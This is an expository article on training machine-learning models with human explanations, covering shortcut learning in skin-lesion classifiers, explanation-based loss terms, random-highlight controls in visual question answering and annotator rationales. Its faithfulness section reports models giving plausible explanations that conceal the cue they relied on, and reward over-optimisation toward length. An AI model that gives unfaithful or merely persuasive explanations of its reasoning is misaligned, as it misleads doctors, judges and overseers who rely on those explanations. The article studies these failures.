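# Training AI systems with human explanations

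## What a human explanation adds to a label

Training AI systems with human explanations is a group of machine-learning methods in which people give a model reasons as well as right answers. In ordinary supervised learning, a person labels each training example, such as marking a photograph of a mole "benign", and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs agree with the labels. An explanation adds a statement or marking that shows why an answer, action or rule is right or wrong. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) reports that the earliest work on text models used explanations mainly so that a model could learn as much from fewer labelled examples. Researchers later used explanations to stop models from relying on the wrong evidence. When large language models arrived, developers extended the idea to comments on a model's own answers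 and to documents that give the reasons behind its rules.

### One set of labels, two rules

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a public archive of skin-lesion photographs that researchers use to train classifiers to sort lesions into benign and malignant. Many of the photographs show a coloured patch on the skin beside the lesion. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes the patches as band-aids, while *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes them as colour calibration charts. Either way, they have no bearing on whether the lesion is cancer. But among the photographs that Nauta and colleagues retrieved, a patch appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign ones (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

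Two rules fit every label in the archive. The lesion rule is to judge every photograph by the lesion. The patch rule is to answer "benign" whenever there is a patch, and to judge the lesion only when there is none. If anything, the patch rule fits better, because judgements of a lesion from a photograph are sometimes wrong, while every photograph with a patch in this archive is labelled benign. The patch is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Neither testing the classifier on photographs held back from training nor collecting ten thousand more from the same source would expose the problem, because those photographs would carry the same patches.

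Nauta and colleagues measured how much a standard image network, VGG16, relied on the shortcut. When they pasted a patch beside the lesion in malignant photographs, the share of cancers that the network caught fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. When they painted artificial skin over the patches in benign photographs, the share that the network correctly classified as benign fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. So the network had learned a good deal about lesions, but a patch was usually enough to override what it had learned.

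Networks newer than VGG16 behave the same way. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) trained four architectures, including a vision transformer, on skin photographs in which half of the benign moles had patches. They then gradually blended patches into melanoma photographs and measured how much the output changed at each step. In all four architectures, the output changed at least eight times as much as in the same architecture trained without patches, and one network switched to classifying the melanomas as healthy. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports a model with 87.5% accuracy on photographs with patches and 61.5% on clean ones.

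Suppose a doctor adds one sentence: "The clinic puts those patches there, so ignore them." This changes no labels, but it rules out the patch rule for all 8,973 photographs. An explanation can distinguish between rules that give the same answers on every available example, whereas a label only gives the right answer for one example. Without the doctor's sentence, separating the two rules would require photographs on which they disagree, here malignant lesions with patches, and the archive has none.

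In the experiments, Rieger and colleagues marked the patches with a program instead of having doctors do it. The program divided each photograph into segments and picked out those whose colour differed strongly from typical light skin. The human contribution was a single judgement, that patches should not affect the model's prediction, which the program applied thousands of times. A large part of the appeal of explanations is that one reason often applies to many examples, while a label applies to only one.

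An explanation also addresses only the cues it mentions. Nauta and colleagues point out that ruler markings occur more often beside malignant lesions, and an explanation that mentions only patches does not stop a model from using the rulers. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) acknowledges that marking the patches does not specify every false cue in the photographs, although training with the marked patches still brought gains. Explanations can be wrong too, and Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased ones will produce a wrong and biased model, just as wrong labels do. Hartmann and Sonntag relay the argument that a person who labels an example correctly may still explain it badly, because explaining takes deeper knowledge than labelling.

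### How a model learns from a label

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training consists of changing them. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For a photograph with the label "benign", a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to "benign". If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.3. The gradient of the loss tells, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this over many examples:

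new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

This procedure does not distinguish between sharpening the network's response to an irregular border and strengthening its response to a patch, because both lower the loss. The larger adjustment goes to whichever change lowers the loss more steeply, and image networks easily detect a bright patch of uniform colour.

Few developers start from random weights. Most use fine-tuning, which means taking a network that has already learned from a large general collection and continuing its training on a smaller, specific one. Nauta and colleagues, for example, took a VGG16 that others had trained on everyday photographs, froze the layers that extract visual features, and trained only the final layers on skin lesions. Developers usually introduce human explanations during fine-tuning too, because people can write thousands of explanations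 but could hardly write billions.

### The forms of explanation and where they enter training

The simplest form of explanation is the highlight, which marks the parts of an input that justify the answer, such as an outline around the lesion in a photograph. The patch masks of Rieger and colleagues do the reverse and mark the parts that must not count towards the answer. A free-text explanation is written in ordinary sentences, for instance "the border is irregular and the colour uneven, which suggests melanoma". Hartmann and Sonntag illustrate both forms with an item from e-SNLI, a dataset in which annotators judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In one sentence a blond child is kneeling on a couch, and in the other the child has brown hair. The highlighted words are "blond" and "brown", and the free-text explanation is that a blond child would not have brown hair.

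Free text can convey more than a highlight, which can only show which parts of the input are important. A highlight cannot supply a fact about the world or a causal mechanism. An outline around a lesion doesn't show why the lesion is worrying, and no outline can convey that the clinic attached the patch. Hartmann and Sonntag therefore expect free text to suit tasks that need more complex reasoning, though they want a more formal account of what each form can convey.

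Two other forms of explanation, written feedback and stated reasons for rules, became prominent with language models. Written feedback is a comment on one particular output: a doctor reads a model's draft report and writes "you have described the border as regular, and it is not". Unlike the other forms, it addresses something the model produced rather than an example prepared beforehand. A stated reason for a rule concerns conduct in general. A developer might instruct a diagnostic assistant to refer every doubtful lesion to a specialist, and add that a missed melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment. A model that has learned the reason as well as the rule can apply that reason to cases the rule's author did not foresee, though whether it does so well is an empirical question.

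Any of these has to reach the weights somehow. One way is through the loss. The developer computes an attribution, a score for each part of the input that estimates how much it influenced the output, and adds a second term that grows as the attributions depart from the human highlight:

total loss = loss on the answer + loss on the explanation

If the patch is marked as irrelevant, a network that relies on it is penalized even when it correctly answers "benign". Hartmann and Sonntag found that this kind of penalty is the dominant method for highlights.

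Explanations can also enter training through the data. For free text, the dominant method in their survey was to translate each explanation into a small executable rule that labels further examples automatically. Another method is to edit the examples. After Nauta and colleagues painted over the patches in the training photographs and retrained, an inserted patch lowered the share of cancers caught from 83.9% to 51.2%. That is still a bad result, but before retraining the share had fallen to 19.1%. Reasons for rules also mostly enter through the data, as documents for the model to train on.

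Human explanations can also serve as examples of what the model should write. The model produces an explanation along with its answer, or produces the explanation first and derives the answer from it alone.

The last place where explanations can enter training is the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and receives a numerical reward for each, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. People cannot read millions of outputs, so developers train a reward model on these choices to score outputs as a human judge would. They then use its scores to train the main model.

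A choice between two outputs, given without a reason, is as ambiguous as a label given without one. Suppose doctors compare pairs of written lesion reports and prefer reports that are more accurate but also longer. "Prefer accuracy" and "prefer length" fit their choices about equally well, so the reward model may end up scoring length. Training against it will then produce longer and longer reports whose scores keep rising after their accuracy starts to fall. This is called over-optimisation, and it can happen with any imperfect score. A written reason for the choice, such as "the other report missed the irregular border", helps show which explanation is right, as the doctor's sentence about patches did for the label.

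There is little evidence on which combination of form and entry point works best. In 2022 Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies that compared them. One study compared adding a loss term with training the model to reproduce the highlights, and the loss term performed slightly better with fewer examples. Another found similar results for highlights and free text, but its data came from e-SNLI, where annotators had been encouraged to reuse the highlighted words in their sentences, so the two forms overlapped. Hartmann and Sonntag's survey covers only text models and excludes rewards and written feedback on outputs. It cites Hase and Bansal's conclusion that an explanation helps only if the model can infer the relevant hidden information better with it than without it. Comparisons should also include annotation time, since in an early experiment on document classification, annotators who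 added highlights took twice as long as those who gave only labels.

Learning from human explanations is distinct from "explanation-based learning", a research programme of the 1980s with a similar name. There the program built its own explanation, using a formal theory of the domain that its designers had supplied, such as the rules of chess. This let it learn a general pattern from a single example. Given a position in which black must lose the queen within two moves, the program proved from the rules why this was so, discarded the pieces that played no part in the proof, and stored what remained as the pattern. The main drawback was that the stored patterns piled up until applying them took more time than it saved. No such theory exists for skin lesions, or for what makes a chatbot's answer good, so people have to supply the explanations.

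### Plausible, faithful and persuasive explanations

A doctor's explanation of a lesion is a claim about the lesion. A model's explanation of its own output is also a claim about the model, and that claim can be false even if everything in the explanation about the lesion is true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Earlier work had often treated the two as one.

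Suppose a classifier that follows the patch rule is combined with a component that learned to write explanations by imitating doctors. Given a photograph of a melanoma with a patch beside it, the system outputs "benign" and the explanation "small lesion, no sign of bleeding". The explanation is plausible, because both observations may be correct and a doctor could well have written them. But it is unfaithful, because the classifier based its output on the patch. A faithful explanation would have been "there is a blue patch next to the lesion". This would be much better for the patient, because any dermatologist would see that the reason was absurd and could disregard the output.

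Explanations also differ in persuasiveness, which is how much they raise the chance that a reader accepts the answer, whether or not it is right. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word as a synonym for plausibility, but a reader's judgement of an explanation can differ from its effect on what they do next. A doctor may find the observations sensible and order a biopsy anyway. Another may barely read them and accept "benign" because the report is confidently worded. Training on readers' approval can reward persuasiveness directly.

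The distinction matters for training because human explanations can teach plausibility far more easily than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. For similar reasons, they argue, people cannot supply correct examples of faithful explanations to learn from. A component trained on human explanations learns how people justify such answers, but the model may not have reached its answer that way. They consider a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with its explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

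In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg show how imitating human highlights could conceal a shortcut. Their example is an invented review by someone who enjoyed a film about the history of Iran and was disappointed only that it was so short. One part of the model is trained to select the words that people would highlight, and another part classifies the review from those words alone. Suppose that in the training data the word "Iran" predicts negative reviews better than "disappointed" does. People avoid giving a country's name as a reason for disliking a film, so the first part can predict "negative" from "Iran" but select "disappointed", which seems an acceptable reason and leads to the same classification. The example is hypothetical, but this kind of training does create the incentive, because it penalises the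 model for highlighting "Iran" but not for relying on it.

Current models do give explanations that omit what influenced their answers. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles images and text, on 50 scenes of coloured polygons about which it had answered correctly, after adding a visual mark that endorsed a wrong answer. The model switched to the wrong answer in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation didn't mention the mark. In one scene, it had correctly reported a polygon as purple but called it red once the marks were added. A language model sorted the explanations and agreed closely with human annotators on a sample. When the researchers also added a misleading written hint, the explanations became more candid but the answers did not improve, with silent errors falling to 6 of 50 and total errors rising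 to 49.

In a cruder example, *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports that several medical models, shown a blank placeholder instead of a heart tracing, confidently described findings that fitted one of the answer options. Models that reason at length before answering seem to do better. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that their written reasoning was generally more faithful than other models', though still not entirely faithful.

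Evidence from medicine on how explanations affect readers is mixed. Umerenkov and colleagues, as summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that physicians were more likely to agree with suggested diagnoses when a language model explained them, even though the explanations contained appreciable errors. But in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, where 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images, balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher when the AI explained its diagnoses than when it did not. In the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, five of the 13 studies that tested whether explanations improved clinicians' performance found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a deterioration.

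Even a clear improvement would not show that the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

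## Penalising a model for relying on the wrong evidence

An explanation loss can build the doctor's sentence about the patches into training. Rieger and colleagues give this loss a weight, λ:

total loss = loss(answers, labels) + λ × explanation loss(attributions, highlights)

A person asks for zero attribution on the patches. At λ = 0 the highlights have no effect, and at a very large λ the labels hardly matter. The objective relies on the attributions being faithful. If they miss part of a patch's effect on the output, training can bring the attribution to zero without removing that part of the effect.

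### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient as their attribution. It measures how much the output would change if one part of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, changed slightly. Their loss has three terms:

loss = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + λ₁ Σᵢ (aᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The term −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ is the usual loss on the label, which rewards correct answers. Here pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The term with λ₁ penalises the network for relying on inputs that a person has marked as irrelevant. The human mask sets aᵢ to 1 if input i is irrelevant and to 0 otherwise, S is the sum of the logarithms of all the class probabilities, and ∂S/∂xᵢ is the gradient of S with respect to input i. Squaring makes the penalty grow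 whether the patch pushes the output towards "benign" or away from it. Training sums both terms over all the examples. The term with λ₂ is ordinary weight decay, which keeps the weights wⱼ small.

Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked better here than probabilities. A short calculation for two classes suggests why. The gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the underlying score. At p = 0.99 that is only about 1% of the score's gradient, so the penalty would be very small for a confident network. The gradient of S, the sum of the log probabilities, is (1 − 2p) times the score's gradient, so at p = 0.99 it is still 98% as large.

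The loss doesn't reward large gradients on the lesion, because even the gradients on relevant inputs should be small far from the boundary between two classes, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. The method also doesn't delete the masked pixels, since people draw masks imprecisely.

### Two cues that always agree

Suppose a classifier receives only two numbers for each photograph. The lesion cue x₁ is +1 if the lesion looks malignant and −1 if it looks harmless. The patch cue x₂ is +1 if there is no patch and −1 if there is one. In this simplified archive the two cues are equal in every training photograph. The classifier computes

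score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers "malignant" if the score is positive and "benign" if it is negative.

The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give +2 for every malignant training photograph and −2 for every benign one, so the labels cannot distinguish between the two sets of weights. If a photograph shows a melanoma with a patch beside it, then x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1. The weights (1, 1) give this photograph a score of 0, which favours neither class, while (2, 0) still gives the correct score of +2.

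The gradient of this score with respect to x₂ is w₂, so a penalty of λ₁w₂² is λ₁ for the weights (1, 1) and zero for (2, 0). Weight decay alone favours the wrong pair, because 1² + 1² = 2 is less than 2² + 0² = 4. With both penalties in the loss, (2, 0) has the lower total penalty when λ₁ is more than twice λ₂. In most of their experiments, Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 and λ₂ to 0.0001.

Small neural networks behaved much like this classifier. On ordinary handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues' network scored 96% on the test set. They then added a grey square to a corner of each image. Its shade encoded the correct digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Test accuracy fell to 55%. When they marked the squares with masks and applied the penalty, accuracy returned to its ordinary level. The researchers had inserted the squares themselves, so no annotator had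 to draw the masks.

They also built tiny coloured images that two rules classified equally well, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead, which required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty masks were enough if every training step included some of the masked images. In another run, the mask covered everything except the corners, and the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks.

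λ₁ is hard to choose. Developers normally tune such a number on photographs held back from training, but those contain the same shortcut, so tuning on them would favour a λ₁ of zero. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the terms for right answers and right reasons are about equally large, and found that being off by a factor of ten did little harm.

All of this assumes that somebody has noticed the shortcut. When nobody has, Ross and colleagues propose training a network, masking the inputs with the largest gradients, training another, and repeating this until accuracy falls or the attributions stop changing. An expert then picks the network that relies on the most sensible evidence. On the digits with grey squares, one round was enough to restore ordinary accuracy.

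### Penalising groups of pixels

A patch is easy to penalise pixel by pixel because every pixel in it is irrelevant, but a colour shortcut is harder to penalise this way. Rieger and colleagues gave each handwritten digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test images. The pixels that carry the misleading colour also make up the digit's shape, so no mask can separate colour from shape.

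Rieger and colleagues replaced the input gradient with contextual decomposition, which measures the contribution of a whole group of pixels. It splits the output of each layer into β, the part that comes from the group, and γ, everything else. After the last layer, β and γ add up to the class scores. The explanation loss is the absolute difference between β and the value a person wants it to have. For the coloured digits, Rieger and colleagues penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape. Accuracy on the inverted colours rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, compared with 10% for guessing. With Ross and colleagues' penalty, it stayed at 0.2%.

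Training with contextual decomposition also takes less computation and memory. Penalising an input gradient requires the gradient of a gradient and more than doubles the memory needed, while β comes from the ordinary pass through the network. However, *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) notes that each type of layer needs its own splitting rule, which may make the method difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks, including today's large language models.

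On the skin photographs, the gain was small. Rieger and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant photograph gets a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen benign one (0.5 is chance). On test photographs without patches, the AUC was 0.87 after ordinary training and 0.89 with their penalty. Discarding every training photograph with a patch gave 0.88. Ross and colleagues' penalty lowered the AUC to 0.75, although Rieger and colleagues had to run it with small batches and little tuning because of memory limits.

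An explanation loss can also train a model to give a feature more importance. Rieger and colleagues trained a network on data about whether defendants reoffend. It wrongly recommended prison for 47% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the network barely helped (44% and 23%), because other attributes, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. When they instead used the explanation loss to increase the importance of race and its interactions, the rates fell to 39% and 20%, with no loss of accuracy.

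### Zero gradient in the wrong places

The two-cue classifier is linear, so its gradient is the same for every input. In a deep network the gradient changes from one input to the next, and the penalty applies only at the training examples. Replace the classifier with

score = x₁ + (3x₂ − x₂³)/2

On the training photographs this again gives +2 and −2. The gradient with respect to the patch cue is (3 − 3x₂²)/2, which is zero at x₂ = +1 and x₂ = −1, the only values that occur in training. The penalty is therefore zero, as it was for the weights (2, 0). But a melanoma with a patch scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the prediction is no better than a guess, as with the weights (1, 1). The score changes as x₂ moves between −1 and +1, but the penalty is computed only at the training photographs, and none of them lie between those values.

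*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* demonstrates this in a trained network with two inputs, one of them a shortcut. After training with the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was parallel to the shortcut's axis at every training point, as it should be, but it curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary by forcing the network to compute a smoother function. The paper also proves a similar result for Gaussian processes, a statistical model of smooth functions. Even if the gradient on the shortcut is zero at every training point, changing the shortcut still changes the output, and this effect shrinks only as the whole function becomes smoother. A function that is too smooth may no longer fit the real task.

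The penalty alone can also encourage this, because a network can reduce its gradients on the irrelevant inputs by reducing all its gradients. On a hard dataset in which half of each image was a decoy, the penalty made the gradients on the decoy tiny in absolute terms, but still about a quarter as large as those on the real digit.

The paper's alternative is to alter the masked region during training and still require the right answer. In the most effective versions, an algorithm searches for the alteration that does the most damage. This tests the network at values of the shortcut that are missing from the training data, so the function need not be smooth everywhere. The method works less well when there are many irrelevant inputs, because the search then misses harmful alterations. Combining the search with the gradient penalty gave the best results on the decoy dataset, with 96.9% accuracy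 against 72.5% for the penalty alone and 67.6% for the search alone.

The skin photographs show what can go wrong with a penalty in practice. The paper reports accuracy separately for cancers and for benign lesions without patches:

| Training method | Benign, no patch | Cancer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
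| Contextual decomposition | 72.1% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Search for harmful alterations | 65.4% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

Without explanations, the network apparently treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer, so it caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms. The gradient penalty removed many of the false alarms, but the network then missed so many more cancers, which is the more dangerous error, that the average fell. Contextual decomposition may have done worse here than in Rieger and colleagues' work because this network was smaller.

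### Random highlights that work as well as human ones

An improvement in accuracy does not show that the highlights caused it. The clearest evidence comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph. Such models often answer from the question alone, for instance answering "yellow" when asked the colour of green bananas. Researchers measure this with VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. The usual answer to "What sport...?" might be tennis in training and volleyball in the test.

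Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to make a model depend more on the picture. They used highlights from people who were given a blurred picture and a question, and who sharpened parts of the picture until they could answer. These highlights covered about 6% of the training data. The method ranks the picture's regions by human importance, and again by the gradient of the correct answer's score. It compares only the rankings because human importance scores lie between 0 and 1, while gradients can be any size. For every pair of regions that the two rankings order differently, the loss grows by the difference between the two regions' gradients.

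Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.5% to 46.7%. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of matching the human ranking to the model's attention scores, which determine how much each region contributes to the later layers. Accuracy stayed at 39.4%. The later layers could still ignore the picture, whichever region had the highest attention score. When the researchers blocked out regions one at a time to measure how much each one affected the answer, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with the attention scores.

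In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) then ran the control experiment. They trained the same kind of model with HINT and with a related method, SCR, which penalises a model if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. They replaced the human highlights either with random ones or with irrelevant ones, made by reversing the human scores so that the least important regions became the most important. The table gives accuracy on the VQA-CP test set, averaged over five runs.

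| Highlights | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The difference between training with and without highlights was statistically significant, but the differences between the kinds of highlight were not. The models were also right and wrong on largely the same questions. With HINT, the version trained on human highlights and each of the other versions were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions.

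Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss helped by disrupting what the model had learned about typical answers. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT. This disruption is an advantage in VQA-CP because the typical answers are wrong in the test. On the standard dataset, where typical answers remain useful, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a slight gain there, but they continued training on all the data, while Shrestha and colleagues used only the examples with highlights.

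To test this account, Shrestha and colleagues dropped the highlights and added a term that pushed the model towards scoring every answer zero, whether right or wrong. Applying the term to a fixed 1% of the data raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.9%.

Models trained on the human highlights were somewhat better than the others at giving the most influence to a relevant region. But even with HINT, only 30% of the correct answers depended most on one of the three regions that people had ranked highest. In the original work, crowd workers compared attribution maps from an image-captioning version of HINT with those from the untuned model. They found HINT's more reasonable in 50% of cases and the untuned model's in 33%. The workers were judging plausibility, so their answers could not have shown that random highlights raise accuracy just as much.

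In a later reply, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) attribute part of the problem to the data. These models receive a list of features for each region, computed by another network, and the features often fail to represent what is in the picture. A highlight may then direct the model to a region whose features do not contain the answer. Reich and Schultz report that methods of this kind can be much more effective when training and testing correct for this. Human highlights might therefore still help when the model's input is good enough. The earlier gains on VQA-CP are not evidence that they do, because random highlights reproduced those gains in full.

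### Better attributions without better predictions

If a penalty works as intended, the attributions should move towards the human highlight and accuracy on new data should rise too. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether the two go together in chest X-rays. In one task, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection of X-rays and 10% from another, and in the test the proportions were reversed. The researchers masked the edges of the images, where the two collections visibly differed. In the other task, recognising pneumonia, the direction from which the X-ray was taken served as the shortcut in the same way, and the highlights were boxes around the affected parts of the lungs.

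They compared several ways of using the highlights. Two similar methods, Ross and colleagues' penalty and GradMask, penalise input gradients outside the highlight. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal responses to an image and to a copy with the pixels outside the highlight shuffled. The simplest method trains only on the shuffled copies. In the table, "overlap" is the area shared by the most influential pixels and the highlight, divided by the total area the two cover.

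| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

For the heart, the method that predicted best did not improve the overlap. For pneumonia, GradMask had the best overlap, but its predictions were no better than chance, while ActDiff predicted best with slightly worse overlap than ordinary training. The AUC of 0.20 without highlights is far below chance because the shortcut favoured the wrong answer in the test. When Viviano and colleagues removed the link between collection and disease, GradMask still increased the overlap for the heart from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94. ActDiff reduced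 the AUC to 0.63.

In artificial images, where the shortcut was a small box in a corner, overlap and accuracy did rise together. X-rays probably differ because their shortcuts need not be confined to one place. If two hospitals' machines produce different contrast, the difference appears in the lungs as well as at the edges, so a mask over the edges does not remove it. Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small and the shifts between training and test data extreme. Still, their results are a reason not to treat an improved attribution map as proof that a shortcut has gone. Testing the model on images where the shortcut predicts the wrong answer is more reliable.

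### Masks that a network learns

These experiments date from 2017 to 2024 and used image classifiers and other models that are small by current standards. A newer method keeps the penalty but doesn't need human highlights. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, argue that poor masks can make a classifier worse, and that good ones take too much human labour to produce. Their system, ALIGN, trains a second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. The masker learns to select a region that is enough for the classifier to predict the correct label with high confidence, while the rest of the image is not. Further loss terms keep the region small and smooth. The two networks take turns training. The masker updates its masks, and then the classifier trains on the labels and on a penalty for attributions that differ from the masks.

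Hong and colleagues report that ALIGN was more accurate than six other methods on two benchmarks whose test images include sources absent from training. They also compared ALIGN's masks with those of a general-purpose segmentation network by adding noise to everything outside the mask. All five classifiers they tried were more accurate with ALIGN's masks. That comparison favours ALIGN by design, because only its masker was trained to keep whatever supports the correct label.

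A learned mask also lacks the extra information that made the doctor's sentence valuable. In the skin archive, a patch alone is enough to make a classifier confident that an image is benign, so ALIGN's objective would reward a masker for selecting the patch. Training on images from several sources might expose such a cue if it didn't predict the label in some of them. If it predicts the label in all of them, the masks add no information to the labels.

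## Turning explanations into additional training examples

A developer can use an explanation to make new labelled examples and train the model on them in the ordinary way, instead of penalising its attributions. This does not depend on faithful attributions, since training evaluates only the model's answers. Most of these methods also work with models that have no gradients to penalise.

### Deleting the highlighted phrases

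Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, trained a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Annotators highlighted the phrases that would lead a reader to see the film or avoid it. For each highlight, the researchers made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less sure of the copy than of the original. They didn't give the copy the opposite label because a positive review that has lost one phrase of praise is usually still positive.

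Their classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It looks for the smallest weights that satisfy a set of constraints:

y(w·x) ≥ 1 − ξ

y(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ′)

Here x is the original review, v is a copy with a phrase deleted, w is the list of weights, and y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The constraint on x alone is the usual SVM requirement that each review fall on the correct side of the decision boundary by a margin of at least 1. The constraint with v requires that deleting the phrase lower the score for the correct class by at least μ. The slack terms ξ and ξ′ allow the SVM to violate a constraint with a penalty.

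Because the score is a sum over words, w·x − w·v is the contribution of the deleted words. Dividing the constraint by μ gives the usual SVM constraint, with (x − v)/μ in place of x. Each highlight therefore becomes a very short extra training example that contains only the highlighted words and has the same label as the review. Standard SVM software can train on these examples without modification.

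Highlighting the right evidence can also weaken a shortcut that nobody has marked. In the simplified skin classifier whose lesion cue and patch cue always agree, an SVM trained on labels alone learns the weights (½, ½), the smallest pair that achieves a margin of 1. If a doctor highlights the lesion, and deleting it sets the lesion cue to zero, the new constraint on the lesion weight is w₁ ≥ μ. With μ = 1, the smallest solution is (1, 0), which ignores the patch. With μ = 0.75, it is (0.75, 0.25), so the patch keeps some influence.

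One of the researchers highlighted eight or nine phrases in each of 1,800 reviews. With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Highlighting only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. An SVM trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on the full reviews, and even worse than one trained on the reviews with the highlights removed.

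Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators to measure the extra work. Three of them took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long when they highlighted phrases as well as labelling the review. The fourth, who was the fastest at plain labelling, took 4.5 times as long. If highlighting doubles the time, 800 highlighted reviews take as long to produce as 1,600 labelled ones, and the 800 gave slightly better accuracy (89.3% against 88.5%). The saving is small and would probably disappear for an annotator like the fourth.

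Deletion is harder in images. Zaidan and colleagues give the example of an annotator who highlights the crossing lines in a handwritten 8, because they distinguish it from a 0. Painting over those pixels in white or black leaves a gap that is a new visual feature.

### A round of interactive correction

Zaidan and colleagues collected their highlights in advance, including many for reviews that the classifier would have classified correctly for good reasons anyway. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, ask for a correction only when the model's reason is wrong. Their method, CAIPI, extends active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples a person should label next, usually those with the least certain predictions.

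In a round of CAIPI on the skin photographs, the algorithm might pick a photograph of a harmless mole with a blue patch beside it, which the classifier labels benign. An attribution method called LIME then divides the photograph into segments, hides random subsets of them and records how the output changes. It fits a weighted sum to these results and shows the doctor the segments with the largest weights. Suppose the patch has the largest weight.

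Here the answer is right but the attribution is wrong, so the doctor marks the patch as irrelevant. CAIPI then makes several copies of the photograph, replacing the patch with random pixels or with the same region from another benign photograph. It labels every copy "benign", adds the copies and the original to the training set, and retrains the classifier. The doctor would have corrected only the label if the answer had been wrong, and nothing if both the answer and the attribution had been right.

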